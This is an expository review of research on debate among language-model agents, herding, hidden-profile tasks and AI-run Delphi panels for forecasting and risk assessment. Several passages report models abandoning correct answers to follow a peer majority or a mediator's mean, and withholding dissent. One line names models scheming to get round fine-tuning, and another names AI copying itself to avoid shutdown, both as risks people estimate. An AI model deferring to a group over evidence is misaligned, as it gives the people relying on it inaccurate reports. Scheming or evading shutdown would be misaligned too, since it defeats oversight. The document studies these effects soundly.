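Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, use a mathematical model to argue that debate does not make identical agents (here, copies of one language model) more accurate on average. The model works like drawing balls from an urn. Suppose each of five agents has an urn with three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one. An agent answers by drawing a ball and putting it back, so it is right 60 per cent of the time. It then sees all five answers, including its own, and adds a matching ball to its urn for each. On average three of the five answers are right, so six of the ten balls in each urn are now for the right answer, which is still 60 per cent. If four answers are right, the share rises to 70 per cent, and if only two are right, it falls to 50 per cent, but these gains and losses cancel over many debates.

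Choi and colleagues prove that an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale, meaning its expected next value equals its present value, whenever that belief equals the average belief of the agents whose answers the agent sees. Identical agents who all see each other's answers meet this condition.

A majority of the five agents is right 68.3 per cent of the time before the exchange and 66.7 per cent after one exchange of this kind. The vote gets slightly worse because all five urns have received the same balls, so the agents now tend to be right or wrong together. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) makes the same point in general terms, that debate can change how strongly the agents' answers correlate without raising their expected correctness.

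New evidence raises, on average, the probability that a forecaster gives to the truth. In the earlier example, a forecaster starts from even odds, finds one clue and says 75 per cent. A second, separate clue will move the forecast to 90 or 50 per cent. The forecaster can't know which beforehand, and the expected forecast is still 75 per cent. But the average probability given to the actual outcome rises from 62.5 to 70 per cent. In the urn model this average never rises, because an answer adds one ball whether it is right or wrong and brings no clue with it.

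Choi and colleagues tested debate on seven sets of questions, mostly with known answers, using five copies of a small model. The table gives the average accuracy.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 0.721 | 0.620 |
| Five copies, two rounds of debate, then a vote | 0.738 | 0.693 |
| Five copies, five rounds of debate, then a vote | 0.705 | 0.676 |
| Five copies, a vote without debate | 0.769 | 0.724 |

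Voting without debate did best for both models, and the copies' average accuracy hardly changed from round to round. But Qwen's advantage from voting over two rounds of debate comes from one test, arithmetic, where voting scored 0.99 and debate scored 0.76. Across the other six tests, both scored 0.73. On arithmetic, debate scored 0.67 after five rounds, below a single copy's 0.81, and the urn model doesn't predict a fall that large.

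The argument depends on the assumption that agents count answers and ignore reasons. Choi and colleagues tried removing this assumption by letting any agent that reached the right answer keep it for the rest of the debate. Accuracy on logic questions after five rounds rose from 0.500 to 0.683. This is impossible in practice because it requires knowing the right answer. When they substituted the majority's answer for the right one, the accuracy of debate improved to about 0.763 on average, still less accurate than the plain vote.

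Later work looks for a realistic substitute. According to *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), belief in the right answer rises on average if agents state their confidence, give more weight to confident answers, and are more confident when they are right. Silver and colleagues found much the same in groups of people. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) gets the same effect by training models so that their own criticism of the debate tends to favour the correct answer. Under the theorem, then, agents can learn from discussion, but only if something makes right answers more persuasive than wrong ones.

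### What reworking the same evidence can't do

Shin (2026), in *The Reasoning Trap*, sets a limit on information instead of correctness. The mutual information between two things is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Let E be the evidence that the agents read at the start, and Oₜ everything they write in round t. If each round's text depends only on the text of the round before, then on average

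I(E; Oₜ₊₁) ≤ I(E; Oₜ).

This is the data processing inequality, a general rule that reworking a message cannot add information about its source. Someone who summarises a summary can lose more details of the original report but can't recover the ones already left out.

Shin's version requires that the agents share the same parameters, that they receive the evidence only once, that each round depends only on the one before, and that the procedure treats all agents' outputs alike. The evidence condition matters most in practice. If the prompt shows the documents again in every round, a model can pick up in round two something it missed in round one, and the bound no longer applies. Shin argues that mixing different models doesn't remove the limit, because no mixture can extract more about the evidence than the first answers contained.

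However, an exchange can improve accuracy without adding information about the evidence. A forecaster who understands the evidence perfectly but reads the question backwards will say 0.1 whenever the right forecast is 0.9. These forecasts contain exactly as much information as correct ones, since anyone who knew about the mistake could reverse them. But their expected Brier score is 0.73, compared with 0.09 for the correct forecasts. A colleague who points out the misreading greatly improves the score and adds no information about the evidence. The bound also covers only the evidence that the agents received, not what a second model learned in training.

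Shin tested the theory on fact-checking, where models judge whether given passages support a claim. A program broke each answer into single statements and scored how well the passages supported them. In one form of debate, the models kept 88 per cent of the accuracy they had without debate, but the support score fell by 43 per cent. When the debate ended in a majority vote, the score fell to 1.7 per cent of its original level. That figure is not very informative, because the result of a yes-or-no vote contains at most one bit of information and no reasons to check.

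Shin also designed an alternative in which one agent asks questions about the reasoning and another answers them by going back to the passages. It recovered 98 per cent of the original support score, so the agents ended about where a single model had started. Human ratings are not a good check on the score either, because raters agreed barely more than chance on how well answers followed the evidence.

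### Giving each copy different documents

Li and colleagues designed InfoDelphi with both results in mind. If identical agents with the same evidence can learn little from each other, an organiser can give them different evidence.

For each question, Li and colleagues collected up to 20 documents and ranked them by how well their words matched the question. They gave the top half to all three copies of GPT-5.4-mini and dealt out the rest in turn, so with 20 documents, each copy read ten shared ones and three or four that no other copy had. Each copy then wrote a probability and its reasons, citing documents by number. In the second round, it saw its own documents again, the other copies' reasons, and the full text of every document they cited. It didn't see their probabilities or the average, and its prompt included an instruction not to converge for the sake of agreement. The panel's answer,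 before any shrinkage, was the mean of the second-round forecasts.

The table gives the unshrunk Brier scores for this system and for versions with one part changed. Li and colleagues ran the main variants on both their question sets.

| What the copies read | What they exchanged | 250 prediction-market questions | 231 questions from FutureX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly different documents | Reasons and cited documents | 0.1647 | 0.2212 |
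| Partly different documents | Nothing | 0.1698 | |
| Partly different documents | Probabilities only | 0.1687 | |
| The same documents | Reasons and citations only | 0.1649 | 0.2426 |
| The same documents | Reasons and probabilities | 0.1815 | 0.2433 |

When copies of a model had partly different documents, exchanging only probabilities improved the score by 0.001, a fifth of the small gain from exchanging reasons. Both gains could be due to chance, but reasons would be expected to help more if exchanging probabilities mostly makes forecasts converge and exchanging reasons sometimes shares evidence.

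Copies that read the same documents and saw each other's probabilities did clearly worse than the full system. Their disagreement fell by about three quarters after one exchange, and their errors became almost perfectly correlated. Li and colleagues conclude that most of the gain from deliberation comes from differences in evidence.

The study's own results on the prediction-market questions don't support that conclusion. Copies that read the same documents and exchanged only reasons scored 0.1649, practically the same as the full system, so withholding the probabilities closed nearly all of the 0.017 gap. On the FutureX questions, however, withholding the probabilities improved the score by less than 0.001, while splitting the documents improved it by a statistically significant 0.021. The study doesn't explain why the two sets differ. An organiser who both splits the documents and hides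 the probabilities has some protection either way, since neither step made the forecasts worse on either set.

The theory Li and colleagues give for splitting the documents also explains less than it seems to. They assume that each document adds an independent error and that a copy averages the errors of everything it reads. Under those assumptions, giving three copies partly different sets of about 13 documents, instead of the same set, lowers the error variance of their mean by 17 per cent. But each copy in the comparison panels read all 20 documents. If one document's error variance is 1, the mean of three copies has a variance of 0.050 when each reads all 20 and 0.0625 when they split them. Splitting should therefore have been slightly worse, at least until the copies pooled what they had found.

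Even without any exchange, the split panel scored 0.1698, better than the 0.1815 of the copies that read everything and debated. A likelier reason for its success is that models don't give every document equal weight. For example, the vivid interview with Sabrina Carpenter misled every copy that read the full set but only two of the three copies in the split panel. Sampling randomness mattered less than the documents. When Li and colleagues turned it off, first-round disagreement among the copies was still 72 per cent of its usual level.

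Debate over identical evidence scored better than averaging independent answers, although a simple reading of the martingale theorem suggests such debate is useless. When one model wrote five answers, each after reading all the evidence, their average scored 0.197 on the prediction-market questions and 0.271 on FutureX (lower is better). Three copies that read everything and debated scored 0.182 and 0.243. Part of this gain probably came from less overconfidence, because the gaps narrowed to 0.006 and 0.015 after the same shrinkage was applied to both methods. On FutureX, however, debate also raised the chance of ranking an event that happened above one that didn't from 0.63 to 0.69, and shrinkage can't change a ranking. The methods may have used different prompts, so the whole gain can't be attributed to discussion.

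### How strongly do models follow a crowd?

In InfoDelphi, one panel of three makes one exchange. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studies hundreds of agents that act in turn and see only how many of their predecessors chose each option. Its design copies Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs and some could see how often others had downloaded each one.

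Hashemi and colleagues had a program write titles and lyrics for 48 songs, with no audio. Each agent picked four titles, read their lyrics, and decided which songs to recommend. For each of 13 models, 1,440 copies did this without seeing other agents' choices. Eight separate groups of 720 saw a running count of recommendations beside each title. Another eight groups also saw the titles sorted by that count. The independent agents' choices measure each song's appeal to the model. Differences among the eight parallel groups show how much the results depend on which agents happened to go first.

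Every model's recommendations moved away from the independent pattern. With counts alone, the models moved about nine times as far as people had in Music Lab, on a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. When the list was also sorted, they moved four times as far. The models without a built-in reasoning step moved 2.4 times as far as the reasoning models with counts alone, and 3.2 times as far with the sorted list. GPT-5, a reasoning model, moved about as far as people had with the sorted list. Models that scored higher on a general index of ability also tended to herd less.

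People's choices also recovered better than the models' did. In 15 of the 16 human groups, later downloads matched the songs' independent appeal more closely than earlier ones did. Among the models, the match improved in some cases and worsened in others, and with the sorted list the average change was about zero. With that list, in all 13 models, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than the song's independent appeal did.

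The comparison with humans is loose, as Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge. People listened to real bands and downloaded songs, whereas the models read lyrics and recommended them. Songs also have no right answer, and following the counts can be reasonable when earlier agents have read lyrics that you haven't. The useful result for forecasting panels is that models can respond strongly to a number even when nobody gives a reason for it. Showing a running average, as in *FutureSim*, invites the same response, but the effect has far less room to build up in a panel of three with one exchange.

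### Agreeing in public

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) finds that models follow bad advice more readily than good, so following others can do harm. Models abandoned right answers much more often when their peers were all wrong than when their peers disagreed among themselves. By the same comparison, peers who were all right had a weaker effect on wrong answers. Telling the models to think step by step, or to reflect before revising, did not reliably prevent the harm from wrong peers while keeping the benefit from right ones.

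Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, work out when a correct minority can still win. An agent that disagrees with the majority either repeats the majority's answer, with probability c, or gives its own. If it repeats the majority's answer, it also adopts that answer privately with probability a. If agents do speak up, others may reconsider, and γ is the net rate at which reconsidering leads towards the right answer. When nearly everyone is wrong, each round multiplies the share of agents with the right answer by

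1 − ca + (1 − c)γ.

With a at 0.5 and γ at 0.6, the correct minority grows by a factor of 1.27 each round if the group withholds 30 per cent of its dissent. At 80 per cent, the minority shrinks to 0.72 of its size each round and eventually dies out. It stays the same size when the withheld share, c, equals γ/(γ + a), which is about 55 per cent here.

If γ is zero, the multiplier can't exceed 1 even when everyone speaks freely. Agents who reconsider are then as likely to move away from the truth as towards it, and the average belief stays the same, as in the urn. This is a particular worry for forecasting because an agent can check a dissenter's solution to a logic puzzle, but on a question about next month's election it can check only the dissenter's facts and arithmetic.

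To measure withholding, Mansuri and colleagues asked each agent for its answer twice, once for the group to see and once with an assurance that nobody would see it. They tested nine models on tasks in which each agent had some of the clues. Discussion helped less the further a group's withholding rate was above its break-even point. Agents withheld less when told to answer honestly and more when told to value cohesion. In a follow-up with four models, forcing agents always to repeat the majority's answer removed almost all of the gain from discussion. Forbidding them to repeat it helped only GPT-4o mini. The pattern also held on two other benchmarks but was unclear on a third, where agents who reconsidered moved away from the truth more often than towards it.

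These results complicate the finding that reasoning models herd less. Mansuri's reasoning models withheld less dissent, but when they went along with a majority, they more often changed their private answer too. Switching off reasoning in the same model increased the gain from discussion. The reasoning models also tended to share clues that supported their own answers. The song experiment measured how far a popularity count shifts a choice, while this one measured whether a group recovers from a shared mistake, so a model can do well on one and badly on the other. The private answers are only a second reply to the same prompt, and Mansuri and colleagues don't treat them as showing what a model really believes.

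### Facts that nobody mentions

An exchange can't add evidence that members keep to themselves. Psychologists study this with the hidden profile, a task Stasser and Titus introduced in 1985. The facts known to everyone favour a wrong option, while facts scattered among the members show that another is right. According to a meta-analysis cited in *Consilience* (2026), people in such groups talk much more about the facts they all know than about those only one of them knows. They also find the right answer much less often than groups whose members all have every fact. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) adds that people tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer.

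A facilitator can help a group share a little more information. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), human groups brought out an average of 1.7 private facts about the right candidate for a job without help, and 2.3 when a language model guided the discussion.

Language models have the same trouble with each other. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks. In one, four agents choose where to evacuate a town. All of them know that West City has hotels ready across a bridge, that East Town has shelter through a tunnel, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't: the river is just below the bridge, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the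 tunnel, or a massive fire is blocking the truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel and leave the driveway to North Hill.

Across 15 models, groups with the facts split among their members chose correctly 30.1 per cent of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7 per cent of the time. The best group, made up of copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67 per cent. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven.

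On 18 of the tasks, Li, Naito and Shirado made every agent disclose all its information at the start to find out whether the agents had failed to share facts or to use them.

| Correct answers on 18 tasks | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Every agent discloses all its facts first | 92.6% | 98.2% |
| Agents share a fact or two and an objection, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |

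The agents could clearly use the facts once they had them. The last row shows a lighter remedy, in which each agent states one or two relevant facts and gives a reason why the leading option might be wrong. They do this for two rounds, then each summarises the best evidence and votes. This recovered most of the loss without giving the agents any extra information.

The 30 per cent figure doesn't measure how often forecasting panels miss a decisive fact, because most of the tasks came from a program that kept only those that agents nearly always failed before talking and nearly always solved when given all the facts. Ordinary news questions rarely fit that pattern. Still, the size of the gap suggests that an organiser shouldn't rely on models to share their information unprompted.

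InfoDelphi partly solves this by sharing the full text of every cited document. But a document that nobody cites is not shared, and if models mostly cite evidence for their own answers, the documents that count against a forecast are the least likely to be shared. Li and colleagues did not test sharing every private document after the first forecasts. That would keep the first readings separate without letting the models choose what the others see.

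### Reading the exchange itself

Li and colleagues describe several exchanges closely enough to show who moved and why. All three of these questions resolved No.

| Question | First forecasts | Second forecasts | What the copies cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would Donald Trump meet Vladimir Putin by 30 November? | 0.97, 0.03, 0.97 | 0.07, 0.04, 0.08 | Articles whose dates showed that the reported meeting had already taken place in August |
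| Would Elon Musk post at least 500 tweets in a week? | 0.12, 0.62, 0.08 | 0.18, 0.18, 0.31 | A study that found over 100 interactions a day, including replies and retweets |
| Would Starbucks say "Comparable Sales" on its earnings call? | 0.94, 0.94, 0.96 | 0.94, 0.94, 0.93 | Company reports that use "Comparable Store Sales", a different phrase |

On the Trump question, the two copies that were nearly certain gave way to the one that disagreed, which had read the articles correctly and hardly moved. The two could identify what they had got wrong, and anyone can check the dates. The movement towards one member instead of the middle, and the specific error behind it, are good signs that the exchange corrected a mistake. If the copies had merely been herding, the majority would have pulled the lone dissenter's forecast up.

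A member that moves because of new evidence cites a document it had not read before and names the fact that changed its forecast. It may also move past the member that supplied the document, because it can add the new fact to what it already had, as the two forecasters with separate clues do when they go from 75 to 90 per cent. But forecasts can also leave the range of the first forecasts without new evidence. On the question about Jaelan Phillips's trade, all three copies ended below the lowest first forecast without learning any new fact about a trade, and they were wrong.

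When an exchange only produces convergence, everyone moves towards the middle, and those furthest away usually move most. The forecasters cite no new documents, their second round of reasons repeats the first, and the mean hardly changes. Sometimes they openly refer to what others chose. In the song experiment, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned popularity in its written reasoning in every record. A forecaster that gives the group one forecast and gives another when asked privately is also more likely to have conformed than learned.

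A single exchange can contain several of these. On the Musk question, the copy at 0.62 accepted that the study had counted more than tweets and dropped to 0.18, while the other two drifted upwards, away from the outcome. The mean still improved, from 0.27 to 0.22. On the Starbucks question, the forecasts barely moved. All three copies had made the same mistake before the exchange, and each had a document that seemed to confirm it.

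The written reasons are also imperfect evidence. Shin's debating models kept most of their accuracy while their reasons drifted from the passages, so a citation is a good sign only if the document contains the fact the model attributes to it.

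## Can AI panels be trusted with risk assessments that no outcome will soon check?

Most of the evidence so far comes from questions that could be checked against events or an answer key. Governments and AI developers also want probabilities for disasters such as a crippling cyberattack, but it will not be clear soon, and may never be clear, whether the panel was right.

### How a risk assessment differs from a forecast

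A forecast of whether jobless claims will exceed 220,000 can be checked within weeks. But a risk assessment often estimates a rate under stated conditions, such as how often criminals with a certain AI model would break into a hospital with certain defences. One successful break-in wouldn't show what the rate is, because it could easily happen whether the rate was 5 per cent or 50.

Forecasts of rare events are hard to score even when the outcome is known. Suppose one panel puts a risk at 3 per cent and another at 0.38 per cent. If the event doesn't happen, their Brier scores are 0.0009 and 0.00001, which hardly differ. Rejecting the first panel's estimate at the usual level of statistical significance would take about 100 independent questions of the same kind with no event, and human extinction is only one question.

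Assessors also build risk estimates from chains of conditional probabilities, such as the chance that someone attacks and the chance that the attack succeeds if they do. Experts estimate the probabilities that nobody can measure, which is slow. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) cites a study of five American nuclear plants that needed several hundred experts and several years.

Extremizing factors, learned weights and the choice of the best model all depend on questions whose outcomes are known. Without such questions, an organiser has no direct way to find an error that the whole panel shares.

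### Five simulated experts

Lorenz and Fritz had language models play every part in a Delphi study. (Tobias Lorenz is not the Lorenz of the Zürich experiment.) For cybersecurity questions, one model played five experts, including a malware analyst, a former intelligence officer and a compliance officer. Each expert gave an estimate with reasons. A mediator, also a language model, wrote the summary for the second round, including the main arguments for higher and lower values.

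The true values of the risks are unknown, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested the method on numbers they could check. They took three published tests of how well AI agents find, exploit or repair security flaws, hid one agent's success rate, and asked the panel to estimate it from the other agents' results.

| Test | Correlation with true rates, GPT-5.1 | Correlation, Claude Opus 4.1 | Average error in points, GPT-5.1 | Average error, Opus 4.1 | Error from guessing the other agents' average |
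|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.97 | 0.95 | 5.7 | 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 0.97 | 0.98 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91 | 0.93 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 16.7 |

When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the agents and tests, the correlations on Cybench and CyberGym fell below zero, so the panels had been relying on prior knowledge of the agents. But they weren't just repeating memorized scores, because the models were off by 13 to 19 points when asked to recall the Cybench results with no other information.

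These results are good evidence that the models can make sensible estimates, but they don't test deliberation, because the panels answered only once. The task was also easier than most risk assessments because the panel saw many similar cases and had to place one more among them. On CyberGym, its largest error came when the hidden agent was better than every agent shown. An unprecedented disaster would also fall outside the range of known cases. The experts' stated ranges were also too narrow, containing the true rate only 39 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on the test.

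Lorenz and Fritz then used AI panels to rerun three studies that had used human experts, this time with two rounds. In the first study, cybersecurity specialists had estimated how likely a criminal was to develop working malware with the help of AI models of increasing ability. The GPT-5.1 panel differed from one human panel by an average of 5 points. But that human panel differed from a second one by 16.6 points, so agreeing with it isn't much evidence that the AI panel was right.

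In the second study, on ransomware (attacks that lock up a victim's data and demand payment), the panels came close to the human medians on probabilities but not on counts. The specialists started from 10 active criminal groups and estimated how many there would be if criminals had a very capable AI model. The human median was 30, GPT-5.1's was 27 and Opus's was 175. The third study was about how much melting ice sheets would raise the sea level. For 2050 under strong warming, both models' medians were about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human figure of 120.

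The clearest advantage of AI panels is that an organiser can repeat the assessment. Rerunning the ransomware study with GPT-5.1 took 11 minutes and cost 11 dollars, while a three-round human Delphi typically takes three to four months. Adding ice measurements published after the original sea-level study lowered GPT-5.1's medians by 11 to 28 per cent.

### How feedback removed a correct answer

One ransomware question was meant to ask about the ransom when a victim pays, but its wording also allowed the average over all victims, including those who don't pay. The briefing gave the average ransom as $550,000 when victims pay and noted that 30 per cent of them do, which makes the average over all victims $165,000. The human experts answered for victims who pay, while four of the five experts in each AI panel answered for all victims.

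The fifth expert in the Opus panel started at $575,000. The mediator reported a mean of $254,000 and noted that one expert was notably higher. That expert had been right, but it deferred to the mean and cut its estimate to $275,000, writing "I was an outlier on the high side for ransom." The other four had not mentioned their arithmetic in their written reasons, so the mediator's summary could not show that they were answering a different question.

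The GPT-5.1 panel also had one expert who read the question as intended. It kept its estimate and explained that the others were probably factoring the chance of payment into theirs. But it gave this explanation in the last round, when nobody could respond.

On the ransomware questions, when one model played different experts, their first answers differed by 2.4 points on average. After the mediator's summary, they differed by 0.5. When different models played the same expert, their answers differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 afterwards. This gap barely shrank because each panel used one model and the panels never communicated. Someone who saw only one panel's final answers would find near-unanimity, even though changing the model would move the estimate by several points. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty by the spread of the first answers and by the disagreement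 between models.

### What can fifty roles played by one model add?

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger panel, with GPT-4o-mini playing 50 experts in 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and a defeater is a doubt that could undermine it. The simulated experts estimated how likely each defeater was to hold up, saw a summary of one another's answers, and answered again, stopping after five rounds or once the standard deviation of their answers fell below 10 points.

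| Doubt about the safety case | Panel's probability | Standard deviation over ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber risks may outpace monitoring | 71% | 6 points |
| Developers have reasons not to shut a system down | 67% | 6 points |
| Serious attacks may stay undisclosed | 69% | 5 points |
| Combined test scores miss real abilities | 68% | 5 points |
| Models scheme to get round fine-tuning | 19% | 5 points |

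Seven of the eight doubts tested were given probabilities between 62 and 73 per cent. These quite different doubts may be about equally likely, or the model may be hedging by answering "about two thirds" to anything that sounds plausible.

Barrett and colleagues checked the method on 100 settled questions from Metaculus and found its forecasts better calibrated than the human crowd's. But calibration alone is a weak test. They also didn't compare the final forecasts with the panel's first-round forecasts, so this check can't show whether the extra rounds helped.

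They regard the small variation between runs as a strength, but fifty independent experts would produce less. Even if the experts' answers had a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of fifty independent answers would vary between runs by only 20/√50, or 2.8 points. The observed 4 to 7 points suggest that the experts in each run moved together after the feedback, or that a few of them dominated the average. The second is possible because the formula gives more weight to experts whose answers change least between rounds. Dalkey's students who held firm tended to be better informed, but when one model plays every expert, holding firm may only reflect the randomness in how the model generates answers.

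Averaging across fifty roles can cancel out random variation, as averaging across plain copies of a model can, but it can't remove a mistake that GPT-4o-mini makes in every role. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced their five specialists with five identical "superforecasters", the panel's estimates moved by only 2 to 3 points.

Safety cases need far more precision than an AI panel can provide if its answers vary by 5 points from run to run. Barrett and colleagues worked through a small part of a safety case, with seven components that all had to hold. To be 95 per cent confident in that part, they needed 99.3 per cent confidence in each component, because 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. Such a panel can't distinguish 99.3 per cent from 97, and seven components at 97 per cent give only 81 per cent overall.

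Roles may be more useful for generating ideas. Bertolotti and Mari (2025), in *An LLM-Based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution*, used panels of 5 or 15 simulated experts, again all GPT-4o-mini, with randomly chosen nationalities, training and fields of work. Over five rounds, an organising model turned their answers into new questions. The panels produced a list of themes without probabilities, so nobody can score it.

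Tensions between countries and the need for collaboration came up in all 12 runs. Environmental impact came up in three runs and psychological effects in two, all with 15 experts. That could be chance, but one would expect a larger panel to list more possibilities. Bertolotti and Mari ran the panel in February 2025 with a model whose training data ended in October 2023, a gap they say matters for a subject that changes so fast.

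### People who argued for months and stayed apart

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament shows how human forecasters handle such questions. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and the rest mostly specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology. They forecast alone, then worked in teams, exchanged written arguments and revised their forecasts.

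Nobody could pay the forecasters for accuracy about the year 2100, so the Institute used reciprocal scoring, in which they also predicted what the other superforecasters and specialists would say and earned more for accurate predictions. They could also win prizes for good written reasons. Hadshar, writing with the Institute, gives the median forecasts for AI. Catastrophe means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction includes a fall in population to below 5,000.

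| AI causes | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. The groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views because the embarrassment of being proved wrong was far off. Those most worried about AI also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

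The discussion also had practical problems. Participants who commented on the announcement recalled waiting more than a week for replies and exchanging hasty notes with a dozen mostly anonymous teammates. One thought calls would have worked better.

Reciprocal scoring didn't settle the argument either. People who predicted others' forecasts well tended to give lower risks, which might mean the lower figures are better. But Hadshar notes that superforecasters scored well mainly by predicting other superforecasters, a small group who have spent years discussing forecasts with each other.

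According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been settled, and superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate on them. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance, and specialists 8.6 per cent, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. The median of many forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. But accuracy on these shorter-term questions did not correlate with people's long-run risk estimates, so it gives no reason to prefer one group's figures for 2100.

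### Eight more weeks on AI risk

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a more intensive discussion that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The participants were 11 people who thought an AI catastrophe unlikely, mostly superforecasters, and 11 specialists who were worried about one. They spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31.

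The sceptics' median forecast of an existential catastrophe (extinction or a permanent collapse) by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts, three said this was because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

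They also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The Institute calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 points to 21.5.

The gap between the two groups narrowed much more when the question changed. The new question covered the next thousand years and counted large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction. The sceptics then gave a 30 per cent chance of a very bad outcome from AI, and the worried group gave 40 per cent. Much of the disagreement was therefore about when things would go wrong and how badly.

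These people still disagreed after eight weeks of argument, whereas simulated experts lose most of their disagreement after one summary. The people may have been stubborn, but their reports at least show that informed forecasters disagree by a factor of more than 100. The two groups' final medians were 0.12 and 20 per cent. The mean of those medians is 10 per cent, while averaging their log-odds gives 1.7 per cent. No outcome is available to show which method is better, and neither average matches what either group believes.

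### A three-step risk

Suppose a hospital group is considering a $3 million safeguard against attackers who use AI to shut down its network for a week. A shutdown would cost $50 million, so the safeguard is worth buying if the risk is above 6 per cent. Three panel members separately estimate the probability of each step in the attack, and multiplying a member's estimates together gives that member's figure for the overall risk.

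| Member | Attackers try | They get in, if they try | The shutdown lasts a week, if they get in | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 18% |
| Ben | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 3.6% |
| Cleo | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1% |

Ana's estimates are 1.8, 2.5 and 4 times Cleo's. These ratios multiply along the chain, so Ana's overall risk estimate is 18 times Cleo's.

Averaging the three overall risks gives 7.5 per cent, which favours buying the safeguard, but averaging each step first and then multiplying gives 5.2 per cent, which doesn't. The first figure is higher because Ana is the most pessimistic at every step. Real panels can show the same pattern. In the tournament, people who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for pandemics and nuclear weapons.

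Now suppose the members see each other's estimates and move almost all the way to the average at each step. Their overall risk estimates become 5.5, 5.0 and 4.6 per cent, and the panel reports a consensus of about 5 per cent. The hospital decides against the safeguard without learning that one member had put the risk at three times the break-even point. If the panel had reported the first estimates, the hospital would also have seen that the largest disagreement was about how long a shutdown would last. It could have investigated that cheaply by timing its staff as they restored the network from backups.

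*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues for giving decision-makers two numbers when uncertainty comes more from ignorance than from chance. If a die has a star on one side, and three other sides might have stars too, the chance of rolling a star is at least 1 in 6 and could be as high as 4 in 6. CSET calls the lower figure belief and the upper figure plausibility. A panel's organiser can likewise report a range, along with who holds each end of it and why, though the range from a panel that uses only one model will usually be too narrow.

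The tournament's organisers similarly wanted to put the groups' views side by side ("Experts think this; accurate forecasters think this") while accepting that both might be wrong. Karger told 80,000 Hours, in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that people debating policy rarely state the probabilities they start from.

### What to discuss and what to keep private

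Discussion is most valuable for finding what everyone has left out, because no formula can add a scenario that no member considered. If the hospital's panel had thought only of outside attackers, a colleague who mentioned a dishonest employee would raise its estimate of the total risk, however well the panel had pooled its earlier numbers. Barrett and colleagues recommend having challengers look for doubts about a safety case in three stages, first from within the team, then from elsewhere in the company, and then from outside it. They cite an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. One reviewer thought it helped that they weren't trying to confirm the system was safe.

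Discussion can also clarify what people disagree about without changing their minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed researchers who had worked with their opponents. About 34 per cent reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent reported no shift, and 41 per cent gave a more complicated answer. Some in the last group had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did.

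None of this requires members to see each other's probabilities, and there are good reasons to hide them. Models move their estimates towards numbers they see, and without an outcome nobody can tell whether a narrower range reflects better judgement or only the influence of those numbers. An organiser can have members discuss scenarios and definitions first and then estimate each step privately. If members exchange numbers later, keeping the first estimates preserves a record of their disagreement.

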